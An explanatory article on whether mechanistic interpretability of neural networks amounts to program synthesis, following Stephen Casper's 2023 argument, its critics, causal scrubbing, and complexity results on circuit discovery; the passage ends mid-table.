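# Mechanistic interpretability and program synthesis: does understanding small networks help make large ones safe?

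## What are mechanistic interpretability and program synthesis?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Program synthesis is an older branch of computer science that builds tools to write programs automatically from a description of what they should do. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that explaining a network requires something much like program synthesis, and critics replied that he had overstated the link.

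### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The *activations* are the intermediate values the network computes between input and output, so they change with every input. The calculation proceeds in *layers*. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function. A single value in such a layer is called a *neuron*.

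A network that returns the larger of two numbers is small enough to write out. Let the inputs *a* and *b* be whole numbers from 0 to 9, and let ReLU be the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two neurons in one middle layer are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)  h₂ = ReLU(b)  output = h₁ + h₂

The weights are 1 and −1 into the first neuron, 0 and 1 into the second, and 1 and 1 into the output. For the pair (7, 4), the activations are 3 and 4, and the output is 7. For (2, 9), they are 0 and 9, and the output is 9. Few people would recognise from the list 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1 that the network computes the larger of two numbers, though they could work it out with a minute of algebra. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

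Most of those models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an *embedding* turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through the network in the *residual stream*, a shared channel that every later component reads from and adds its result to. Two kinds of component alternate. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text, for instance from an earlier mention of a name to the position where the model predicts the next word. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and has the same basic design as the two-neuron network above, but with thousands of neurons. Finally, the *unembedding* converts the final state of the stream into a score for every possible next token.

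The *recurrent network* is an older design for sequences. It reads one item at a time, applies the same weights at every step and keeps its memory between steps in a list of numbers called the hidden state. To find the largest number in a list, it could store the largest number so far in the hidden state and compare each new number with it.

Single neurons in large networks are often hard to interpret, so researchers look for *features*. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes a feature as a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower". A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of neurons. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one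 task, turning some features into others. Nanda says that both terms are fuzzy.

A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case the features' directions must overlap. This is called *superposition*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives it as one explanation of why a single neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A popular tool for separating these features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

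### Proposing an explanation and testing it

Behavioural interpretability, as Bereska and Gavves use the term, studies a network only by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, in their account, aims to specify the network's computation completely, perhaps in a form "as explicit as pseudocode". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a somewhat different goal, which is to find intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the network's low-level details. Such an algorithm can omit details that a complete specification must include. Much of the disagreement over whether mechanistic interpretability is feasible depends on which of these two goals people have in mind.

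On either definition, the work divides into two jobs. The first is to propose a *mechanistic hypothesis*, a specific claim about which computation the network, or a part of it, performs. For the two-neuron network, a good hypothesis is that the first neuron computes how much *a* exceeds *b*, or zero if it does not, the second holds *b*, and the output adds them. A rival hypothesis might be that the network adds half the sum of the two numbers to half the distance between them. This also gives the larger number for all 100 possible pairs, so checking outputs cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, which differ only in their intermediate steps.

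The second job, testing, therefore means reaching inside. In an *ablation* a researcher removes or replaces part of the network's activity and sees what depends on it. The replacement matters more than one might expect. In the two-neuron network, suppose the researcher ablates the first neuron:

- With zero ablation the neuron's value becomes 0 and the network simply returns *b*, which is still the right answer for 55 of the 100 pairs.
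- With mean ablation the neuron takes its average value over all pairs, 1.65. The output is then *b* + 1.65, which is never right.
- With resampling ablation the neuron takes the value it had on some other pair, picked at random. The network is then right about a third of the time.

So the same neuron looks half dispensable under one test and indispensable under another, because zero is what it outputs whenever *a* is not the larger number, whereas 1.65 is a value it never takes in normal use. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. It argues that when researchers say a component does not matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. Deleting the component tests a different claim, and can push the rest of the network into states that never occur in normal use. Resampling keeps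 the usual spread of values and breaks only their connection with the current input.

*Causal scrubbing* extends this idea from single components to whole hypotheses. The researcher diagrams both the network's actual computation and the simpler computation that supposedly explains it, then states which node in the simpler diagram corresponds to which node in the network. An algorithm uses this correspondence to determine which activations should be interchangeable, swaps them at random, and measures how much performance the network loses. If the first neuron holds the excess of *a* over *b*, its activation on the pair (7, 4) can be replaced with its activation on (9, 6), where the excess is also 3. The second neuron's activation can come from (1, 4), and the output is still 7. A cruder hypothesis, that the first neuron only registers *whether* *a* is larger, would also allow its activation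 to come from (9, 1). The output would then be 8 + 4 = 12, so the cruder hypothesis fails.

The test checks only whether the hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups, a limitation Redwood Research acknowledges. A hypothesis that the first neuron holds the *square* of the excess would group the pairs in the same way, so the swaps would not expose the error. Performance under scrubbing is therefore a proxy for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

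Causal scrubbing also requires someone to come up with a hypothesis first. For the two-neuron network, that took a little algebra. Program synthesis is a possible way to find hypotheses for larger networks.

### Three ways to arrive at a program

Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define program synthesis as automatically finding a program, in some programming language, that satisfies a specification of what the user wants. The specification can be a logical statement. For the running example, it might require the result to be at least as large as both *a* and *b*, and equal to one of them. A synthesiser would search through possible programs and return something like "if *a* > *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*". In their summer-school lecture notes, *Program Synthesis*, Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues (2023) contrast this with ordinary verification, where a programmer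 writes both the specification and the program and then has to prove that they agree. A synthesised program is correct by construction, at least in the setting they describe.

The specification can also consist of input-output examples. *Program induction* is inferring from examples the procedure that produced them, though some authors use the term interchangeably with program synthesis. *Programming-language translation* rewrites an existing program in another language while keeping its behaviour.

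| Task | Starts from | Returns | For "the larger of two numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program synthesis | A specification | A program that meets it | "At least *a*, at least *b*, equal to one of them" becomes code |
| Program induction | Examples | A procedure that could have produced them | (7, 4) → 7 and (2, 9) → 9 become code |
| Programming-language translation | Existing code | Code in another language with the same behaviour | A Python function becomes a Java function |

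Casper maps these tasks onto interpretability. A researcher who collects a network's inputs and outputs and looks for a program that fits them is doing synthesis or induction. One who reads the weights and writes an equivalent program is doing something close to translation, with the weights as source code in a very awkward language.

Each route has its own problems. Examples can fit more than one program. For instance, (7, 4) → 7 and (9, 2) → 9 fit both "return the first number" and "return the larger". An interpretability researcher can rule out the first program by running the network on (2, 9), which someone with a fixed set of examples can't do. But running the network won't show her whether it compares the numbers or averages them and adds half the distance between them. Translating the weights can in principle settle that, provided the translator keeps the intermediate steps as well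 as the final answers, which an ordinary translator between programming languages doesn't have to do. Mechanistic interpretability therefore requires a little more than any of the three tasks as normally defined, because the program must match how the network works as well as its results.

MIT CSAIL's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* describes the standard machine learning problem, finding a function whose behaviour closely matches a dataset, as a special case of program synthesis. On that view, training has already found a program, and the remaining task is to produce a version that people can read.

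### The comparison with a compiled binary

Interpretability researchers had their own analogy with programs before Casper wrote. A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and comments, into a *binary*, a long string of machine instructions without them. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the software does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah proposed treating neural networks in the same way. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the machine's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Nanda started with the same comparison when explaining mechanistic interpretability on the podcast AXRP in February 2023.

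Olah meant the analogy to explain how anyone could understand a function with so many possible inputs. The two-number network has only 100, so a table of them would be enough to understand it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Reverse engineers can understand software with that many possible inputs because the code is a finite description of what happens on all of them, and a network's weights are too. Olah concluded that researchers must first find the variables, since a reader can't understand a line such as "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for. He also concluded that they should expect the job to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard method and no short answer.

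The parallel with software reverse engineering is imperfect. A binary comes from source code that a person wrote and understood. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that training goes straight from an objective to the weights, and that "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Nanda described another difference in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, after a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Software usually stores its inputs in standard formats, which give the investigator a place to start, while working out how a network represents anything is a large part of the task. Other methods carry over well. Reverse engineers distinguish static analysis, reading the code, from dynamic analysis, watching it run on chosen inputs, and Nanda saw the same division between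 studying weights and studying activations.

Professionals seldom try to recover a whole program, which surprised him. Yona explained that to find where a piece of software checks its serial number, one can set a trap on every instruction that opens a pop-up window, enter a false number, and see which trap is triggered, without reading the rest of the binary. Nanda later moved in this direction too. When he spoke to Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and no longer hoped to reverse engineer AI models fully. An explanation that answers one question about a network may need a far smaller program than an explanation of the whole network.

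### What makes a model or a task a toy

A *toy task* is one simple enough to study closely, usually because people already know a short program for it. Finding the larger of two numbers is a toy task. A *toy model* is a network that researchers have made small or simple for the same purpose. Bereska and Gavves describe a well-known one, which squeezes a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

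h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here *W* is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. With five features and two dimensions, the whole model is small enough to draw. Researchers built it to find out when superposition arises, not to deploy it.

A simple model does not always have a simple task, since a model with only two layers may be trained on ordinary text. Conversely, researchers may study how a general-purpose language model performs one narrow and very simple task. In Nanda's example, a sentence introduces John and Mary and stops just before naming the person to whom John gives some milk, and the model has to supply "Mary". Success in either setting does not show how much harder it is to explain a network in real use than to explain a toy model. This difference in difficulty is the *tractability gap*.

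Olah described toy networks with few inputs as a way of dodging the problem of enormous input spaces. Nanda still saw a use for them. His notes sketch a procedure in which a researcher trains a toy model to show some behaviour of interest, works out how the model produces it, extracts the characteristic pattern, and then searches the real network for that pattern. He counted a match as evidence, though not rigorous, about what the real network is doing.

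Whether that procedure can work depends on two questions. The first is whether explaining a network is a program-synthesis problem, with all the difficulty such problems bring. The second is whether work on small networks helps with large ones. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because even if the search for explanations becomes very hard as networks grow, small models might still supply the concepts and tests that make a partial search worthwhile.

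## Why would explaining a network require finding a program?

Casper set out his case in February 2023, in the fifth and sixth posts of his twelve-part *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. When Filan (2023) interviewed him on AXRP three months later, he was a PhD student at MIT and had helped develop a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, which are behaviours that someone has deliberately hidden in a network. In the posts he judged interpretability tools by a similar standard, whether they help an engineer find or fix something. By that standard, he thought, people who study interpretability for AI safety had spent years on problems unlike the ones that worried them.

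### The argument step by step

The argument runs through both posts. In order, its steps are:

1. Explaining a network takes two jobs, proposing mechanistic hypotheses and testing them, and proposing them is the hard one.
2. A mechanistic hypothesis is a program. Anyone who proposes one is therefore doing program synthesis, program induction, programming-language translation or something very close to them.
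3. All three are difficult, and the methods that work on small problems fail on large ones.
4. Mechanistic interpretability has succeeded only on tasks for which a person could easily write the program.
5. Nobody should use deep learning for tasks like that, so the failures that matter will come from networks doing something harder.
6. There is therefore no reason to expect that explaining toy problems by hand will help with real ones.
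7. Mechanistic interpretability can become practical only if researchers automate the proposing of hypotheses.

Casper thought testing hypotheses was easier than proposing them, because he saw causal scrubbing as a promising way to test them. But it can only test a hypothesis that someone has already proposed.

One might try to generate hypotheses automatically by deleting parts of a network for as long as its performance holds up and treating what is left as the mechanism. Casper regarded this as a form of compression. He cited a 2020 experiment in which Ramanujan and colleagues got networks with random weights to perform a task by removing selected connections, without adjusting any weights. The remaining subnetwork did the task even though the full network did not. So a subnetwork that does a task on its own may not be doing it inside the full network.

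Casper relied on textbooks, including the one by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, for the difficulty of synthesis and induction. He also noted that translating Python to Java still took many hand-written rules, and that language models had had only limited success at it by 2020. He expected translating a network to be harder still, because Python and Java consist of discrete symbols that people can read and weights do not. Some of this evidence is out of date, because language models now write and convert ordinary code far better than they did in 2020. But they learned to do so from enormous amounts of human-written code, and no comparable collection pairs trained networks with explanations known to be correct.

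The step about deep learning comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, instead of using opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Casper drew the wider lesson that if a person can easily write a program for a task, people should run that program and keep neural networks for tasks nobody knows how to program. So when an advanced system fails in a high-stakes setting, the mechanism behind the failure probably won't be simple, and success at explaining simple mechanisms is weak evidence that researchers could explain it.

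Casper also discounted the successes because researchers had chosen the tasks themselves and hadn't said how. Suppose people can explain only one in twenty of the things a network does. If researchers try twenty and publish the one they can explain, their paper will look the same as if they could have explained all twenty. Casper found most of the published explanations fairly compelling but doubted that they were typical.

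### The exchange in the comments

One commenter thought Casper made some interesting points but put several of them too strongly. The commenter called it "possible but far from obvious" that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis, induction or translation. It might be fair to urge interpretability researchers to pay more attention to those fields, the commenter wrote, but accusing them of "reinventing" something was far too strong. The commenter also defended toy problems, arguing that understanding small mechanisms deeply can bring benefits that are hard to foresee, and that scientists have often solved real problems with theories that began with toy ones.

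In the heading of his post, Casper now claims that mechanistic interpretability requires "something much like" program synthesis, induction or translation, but the critic quoted the heading without those three words. Casper also omits them in his summary at the end of the series. He may have added them in response to the criticism, or the critic may have been abbreviating. The words matter because if explaining a network is program synthesis, the limits of synthesis are also limits on interpretability, but if it is only much like program synthesis, someone has to show that the likeness extends to whatever makes synthesis hard.

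Casper (commenting as scasper) replied that unforeseen benefits were completely plausible, but that the point was "a little hand-wavy" and it was far from obvious that such benefits would help safety in particular. He accepted that toy problems have helped science but doubted they would help here, for two reasons. First, toy problems are fundamentally more tractable than real ones. He asked readers to imagine a program synthesis research programme in which people wrote simple algorithms by hand, for search or modular addition, and then studied them. Second, he thought toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and he saw no clear trend towards that after six years of work on circuits.

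To explain a network, a researcher has to find out which program training produced, and it may not be the one she would have written. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and found that it had learned to do the sum with trigonometric functions, which few programmers would think of using. So people could easily write programs for the tasks in these studies, but it doesn't follow that they could easily guess the programs in the networks. The comparison with hand-written algorithms is still partly right, because a researcher who explains a network only because she already knew how to solve its task has not gained a method for tasks she doesn't know how to solve, just as writing a sorting program by hand doesn't make any tool better at writing programs.

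*The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* treats this as an advantage and compares toy networks to the peas and mice that biologists study. Because researchers know what a toy network is supposed to compute, they can check whether it learned that computation or a shortcut, and whether different training runs produce similar mechanisms.

Whether six years without competitive tools counts against the approach depends on what held it back. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's request for research proposals, argues that scalability was not the bottleneck. It says researchers almost never understand what is happening in a network at all, so they don't yet have good methods to scale and should first get very good at understanding small pieces. Olah gave a similar defence in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, calling small pieces an "epistemic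 foundation" for thinking about interpretability. By his demanding test, a researcher who understands a piece should be able to write its weights by hand. He also acknowledged that it is a struggle to get from such pieces to an understanding of a large network.

Starting with a small model has helped in at least one case in neuroscience. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes how researchers developed a method of silencing different combinations of a network's elements, which would have been hard to develop in a complex model. They later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. However, a computer can repeat this method, and Casper mainly objects to explanations that a person has to think up each time.

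Another commenter asked why Casper had left out the comparison with reverse engineering a compiled binary, which Olah and Nanda had both discussed. Casper replied that they had offered an analogy but no method. He wanted automated techniques, and pointed to existing work on extracting decision trees from networks and distilling networks into programs in specialised languages, though he admitted that this work had not yet scaled either. The commenter thought it was too early to judge, because the field was small and Olah's and Nanda's posts were only a year old.

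The disagreement was partly about how much of the field's effort should go to toy models. Casper called exploratory work on them valuable and wanted it to continue, but not to take up most of that effort. He also asked the people doing it to explain how it could plausibly lead to practical methods. Appealing to unforeseen benefits doesn't meet that request, since the same appeal would justify basic research on almost anything.

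In the seventh post, Casper also challenged readers to take a trained network and recover the program that had produced its training labels. He offered two networks, one of them a single-layer transformer, and conceded that the problems were still toys. But they removed one source of bias, because the people explaining the network would not have picked the task. People proposed two solutions for the transformer. Casper called the later one impressive and its case compelling, but noted that the two gave fairly different pictures of the same process. He also still wanted to know why the transformer seemed to make mistakes only near certain curved boundaries. People could evidently make progress by hand on a task they had not chosen, but they did not agree on one account of what the network did.

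### If every theory is a program

A later reader of the fifth post questioned the step from "hypothesis" to "program". Astronomers have looked for equations that predict how stars move, and chemists for equations that predict reaction rates. Anyone could write those equations as programs. If that is enough, then all of science is program synthesis, and saying that explaining a network requires finding a program means only that it requires finding an explanation.

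On that reading, the poor record of synthesis tools is irrelevant to interpretability. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line of code, and he found it without an automated search. The difficulty of finding a theory comes from the length of its program, since the number of candidates grows quickly with length, and from the lack of a suitable language to write it in, rather than from the fact that it can be written as a program. The same reader thought the real skill was finding such a language. In a language with a built-in function for the larger of two numbers, the explanation of the two-neuron network is a single word. In one with only addition, subtraction and ReLU, it is a short formula, and in the language of weights it is the list 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

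The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that explaining a network in real use requires finding a *long* program, with many interdependent parts, in a language that researchers don't yet have. Casper's main reason for thinking that real networks are like this is that people use deep learning where they cannot write the program themselves. His argument therefore depends on the step he took from Rudin much more than that step's place in the argument suggests.

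The narrower claim is also more favorable to toy models than Casper was. If researchers lack the right language, small networks are an obvious place to look for its concepts. Superposition may be one such concept. People can study it in a model with five features and two dimensions, then use it to describe what they see in much larger models.

### What access to the weights changes

Someone who synthesises a program from examples sees only inputs and outputs. An interpretability researcher can also see and change the weights and activations, so she can check a hypothesis one piece at a time. In the two-neuron network, she can test a claim about the first neuron by swapping activations, without any hypothesis about the second.

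Checking each part of a program separately can greatly shorten the search for it. Suppose a program has ten parts, with 100 candidates for each. Someone who can check only the finished program faces 10²⁰ combinations (100¹⁰), while someone who can check each part separately has to test at most 1,000 candidates (10 × 100).

But she gets the full saving only if she knows where one part ends and the next begins. Training doesn't mark the boundaries, and superposition can spread several features over the same neurons. If she can't change one part without disturbing the others, she may have to go back to testing combinations.

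Casper allowed for access to the weights when he compared working from them to translation, so the objection doesn't refute him. But it means that the difficulty of synthesizing programs from examples alone is a poor guide to the difficulty of interpretability.

Casper's comparison with translation is also odd. A network's weights and architecture already form a program, which a computer can run and which behaves exactly as the network does. A translator from Python to Java starts with a program that people understand and has to preserve its behaviour. Explaining a network is closer to reverse engineering a binary, because the program already works and has to be made understandable. Casper can still maintain that a complete explanation requires rewriting an unreadable program as a readable one, and that this is very hard. But the track record of Python-to-Java translators doesn't show how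 hard it is, because they never had to make an unreadable program readable.

### When part of an explanation is enough

Many questions about a network don't need a complete explanation. Suppose a researcher knows that the second neuron in the two-neuron network holds *b*, but has no idea what the first one computes. She does know that the first neuron ends in a ReLU, so its value is never negative, and that the network adds the two values. That is enough to prove something about all 100 pairs:

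output = h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0 + *b* = *b*

She can prove that the output is never smaller than *b* without knowing that the network finds the larger number. This property is one clause of the specification a synthesiser would start from, rather than a program. The full specification requires the result to be at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them. To prove the other two clauses, she would have to understand the first neuron as well. So not every useful mechanistic hypothesis is a program.

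Casper doubted that proofs would achieve much with real networks. Tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network behave in unexpected ways, and engineers had not adopted the existing methods for proving things about networks. He was more hopeful about looser goals such as *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in which a monitor raises an alarm when a network arrives at its output by an unusual internal route. Casper thought that decent hypotheses might be good enough for that, and that researchers might be able to automate producing them.

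Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network an explanation has to cover. In the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argues that current work fails to explain much of models' performance, and infers that it is far from its ambitious goals and probably far from being useful. Another doesn't find this obvious, and favours projects that start with a practical question, such as why models hallucinate or refuse requests, and use the answer to change the behaviour.

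They could both be right, because how much of a model a researcher must explain depends on what she wants to know. To find out why it refuses a harmless request, she only needs to find the part responsible, much as Yona could find a serial-number check without reading the whole binary. To show that it contains no trojan, she has to rule one out everywhere. Even if an explanation accounts for 99 per cent of a model's performance, a trojan that affects one input in a million could sit entirely in the remaining 1 per cent. She has to explain that part too, unless she can prove that it doesn't matter, as with the lower bound on the two-neuron network. Casper's argument is therefore much stronger when the aim is to show that a network has no hidden fault than when the aim is to explain a behaviour someone has already seen. Whether partial explanations have made any system safer is a separate question.

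### Simple tasks inside complicated systems

It is plausible that nobody needs deep learning for a task that a person could easily program, but a task that does need it can have parts that are easy to program. Nobody can write a program that continues any English text as well as a language model does, but a person could write a short program for some parts of that job, such as closing the brackets in a piece of code or supplying "Mary" in the sentence about John and the milk. Similarly, many of a web browser's routines could each be explained on one page, though the whole browser could not.

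Rudin's advice therefore still leaves a reason to study how a language model supplies "Mary". An engineer who needs only that answer should write the short program, but a researcher who wants to understand the language model can't replace it with that program, because the model does much more.

Casper knew that researchers had explained entire toy networks and simple processes inside larger ones, but he counted both as easy cases. He worried that harmful behaviour in future systems would have a more complicated cause. That forecast needn't hold for every kind of harm. The logic of a trojan, for example, can be as simple as "if this phrase appears, behave differently", and the difficulty is finding it among billions of weights. Casper regarded detecting trojans and detecting deception as very similar technical problems, but he expected deceptive behaviour to involve a substantial amount of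 circuitry, most of which a one-line description would leave out.

Even if every part of a network were simple, someone would still have to find the parts and work out how they interact. If a network contained a million simple parts and a team explained one a day, the team would need more than 2,700 years. The number of parts is a better argument for automation than the difficulty of program synthesis, because it holds even if each part is easy to explain.

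Explaining a network may not have to be fully automatic. A reader of the sixth post thought full automation was too high a bar because human thought is so useful. The reader suggested that researchers combine human labour with computation, and aim for the labour to grow more slowly than any power of the network's size. If labour grows in proportion to size, a network 1,000 times larger takes 1,000 times as much work to explain. If it grows with the square root of size, the larger network takes about 32 times as much, which still misses the reader's target. If it grows with the logarithm of size, each doubling adds the same amount of work, and the larger network adds that amount only about ten times.

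People could meet that target and still solve some problems by hand, as long as they didn't have to solve them again for every part of every network. Someone who works out one kind of circuit in a toy model and gives a computer a way to recognise it may never need to repeat the work. Explaining toy networks by hand would be wasted effort only if the lessons seldom applied to larger networks, and comparing interpretability with program synthesis can't show whether they do.

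## How hard is the search for an explanatory program?

Searching for an explanatory program is hard because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, and because many different programs can fit the same evidence.

### Too many programs to try

Suppose a language has 20 operations and a program is a sequence of them. Then there are 3.2 million (20⁵) programs of length 5 and about 10¹³ (20¹⁰) of length 10. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about three seconds to try every program of length 5, four months for length 10 and a million years for length 15.

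Synthesis tools get further than this because they don't try every program. The 2017 survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh covers several ways of pruning the search:

- The user can restrict the language, or write most of the program and leave gaps for the tool to fill.
- *Enumerative search* builds programs from small fragments and drops any fragment that gives the same results on the examples as one it already has, such as *b* + *a* when it has *a* + *b*.
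- *Deductive search* works backwards from the required output and splits the problem into smaller ones.
- *Constraint solving* turns the problem into a logical formula, so that a solver can rule out many programs at once.
- *Stochastic search* changes a program at random and mostly keeps the changes that bring it closer to the specification.

Pruning can save a lot of time and make longer programs reachable. If a tool could rule out half of the 20 operations at every step, it would have only 10¹⁰ programs of length 10 to try, which would take under three hours instead of four months. But each added step would still multiply the work by ten, so programs of length 20 would take about three million years.

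Enumerative search also has to change before an interpretability researcher can use it. For the two-neuron network that finds the larger of two numbers, an enumerative tool might already have the program "add the excess of *a* over *b* to *b*". It would then drop "add half the distance between the numbers to half their sum", because the two programs always give the same answer. That is fine for someone who wants working code, but a researcher who wants to know how the network works needs to keep both until she can tell which one it uses. She can find out by adding the network's activations to the specification, so that for the input (7, 4) a program must produce 3 and 4 as intermediate values before it returns 7. This helps only if she knows which activations correspond to steps in the program.

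### Too many programs that fit

There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, functions that take five bits and return one bit, because a function can return 0 or 1 on each of the 2⁵, or 32, possible inputs. Each input a researcher checks rules out half of the remaining functions. After 20 checks, 2¹², or 4,096, functions still fit. On any input she hasn't checked, half of them return 0 and half return 1, so without some further assumption, she can't infer anything about the other 12 inputs from the 20 checks.

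With five bits, she can check the other 12 inputs. But 50 bits give about 10¹⁵ inputs, which would take 36 years to check at a million a second.

Researchers usually also assume that the program is short. In the language with 20 operations, programs of length 5 can compute at most 3.2 million of the 4.3 billion functions. If each check ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 checks would leave about three of these programs, compared with 4,096 functions if the search started from all 4.3 billion. So if a short program exists, it is easier to find and to distinguish from the other candidates.

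Longer programs create a different kind of ambiguity, because many of them compute the same function. There are about 10¹³ programs of length 10 but only 4.3 billion functions, an average of more than 2,000 programs per function. Checking all 32 inputs identifies the function exactly, but may leave thousands of programs that compute it in different ways. The shortest isn't necessarily the one the network uses, because training doesn't search for the program that people would find simplest. The network that learned modular addition, for example, used trigonometric functions.

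Synthesis tools often deal with ambiguity by proposing a program, looking for an input on which it fails, adding that input to the examples and trying again. Interpretability researchers can do the same, since they can run the network on any input. But to know when to stop, they have to show that the program matches the network on every possible input.

### Which searches for circuits are intractable

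These numbers show only that brute force fails, and there could still be a clever shortcut. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can show when a shortcut is unlikely. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies it to the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, measuring a circuit's size in neurons. A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that still gives the network's output when all the others are deleted. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ sets of neurons to consider.

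Many of the problems they studied are *NP-hard*. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is *NP-complete* if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that are probably harder still.

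| Task | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most *k* neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose deletion changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most *k* neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Not known |

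Whether a circuit must match the network on one input or on every input matters most for sufficient circuits. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Checking it on every input may require searching all of them for a disagreement, so even checking a proposed circuit can be hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why some circuits look faithful on a test dataset but fail on other inputs.

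A minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. A small example shows why finding one is so hard. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting either neuron alone changes the output, but deleting both leaves it the same. A method that tries deletions one at a time would therefore keep both neurons. To rule out such cases in general, a researcher has to consider pairs, triples and larger groups.

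Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small sufficient circuits stays intractable even when the network has few layers. The same holds when several other properties are kept small, such as the number of inputs or the size of the largest weight. They also considered five ways to approximate the smallest circuit, including algorithms that may fail in a small number of cases, and ruled out all five.

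Some easier questions are still useful. A researcher can do the last task in the table by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the right output, and the researcher knows one neuron it can't lose, although others may be unnecessary. This takes at most one run per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit *quasi-minimal*. They argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small, is well suited to finding these circuits. That would explain why the method sometimes gives interesting results but also returns circuits with unnecessary parts.

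Questions about a small part of a network can also be manageable. If a researcher suspects that 20 particular neurons affect the output on a given input, she can test whether deleting any combination of them changes that output. There are about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

### Why trained networks might be easier

An NP-hardness result means that no fast method is likely to work on *every* network. Such proofs usually construct networks that encode a problem already known to be hard, and training may never produce networks like those. Finding the weights that best fit a dataset is also intractable in the worst case, but people routinely train large networks.

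The comparison with training is encouraging but imperfect. Training succeeds if it finds any weights that work well, and there may be many such weights, but an explanation has to be true of the particular weights that training found.

A better precedent may be satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use solvers that handle many large formulas. When they concern only one input, several of the circuit problems can be converted efficiently into satisfiability problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers. They also proved that the problem for sufficient circuits that must work on every input belongs to a harder class, so it probably can't be converted this way. Another option is *network verifiers*, tools for proving properties of a network across a range of inputs.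 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find circuits with provable guarantees in vision models.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they say the evidence so far is against this. They point to experiments in which different methods returned different circuits, or circuits that did not match the network's behaviour. That evidence is fairly indirect. Methods could return different circuits because the right one is hard to find, but also because several circuits are equally good or because each method defines a good circuit differently.

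The theorems also cover only part of an interpretability researcher's work. After finding the circuit where a computation happens, she still has to work out what it computes. On the other hand, she often doesn't need the smallest possible circuit. If she wants to know why a model refuses harmless requests, a circuit with a few unnecessary neurons may be good enough. But to show that no trojan is present, she needs a claim about every input, and complexity theory suggests that problems of this kind are the least likely to be tractable.

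### Whether there is only one explanation

Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher might find several explanations and have no way to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in their results, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. There is therefore ambiguity both in where a computation happens and in what it is.

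Some of the same researchers give a minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A network has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are four possible circuits:

| Nodes kept | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 | Matches the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |
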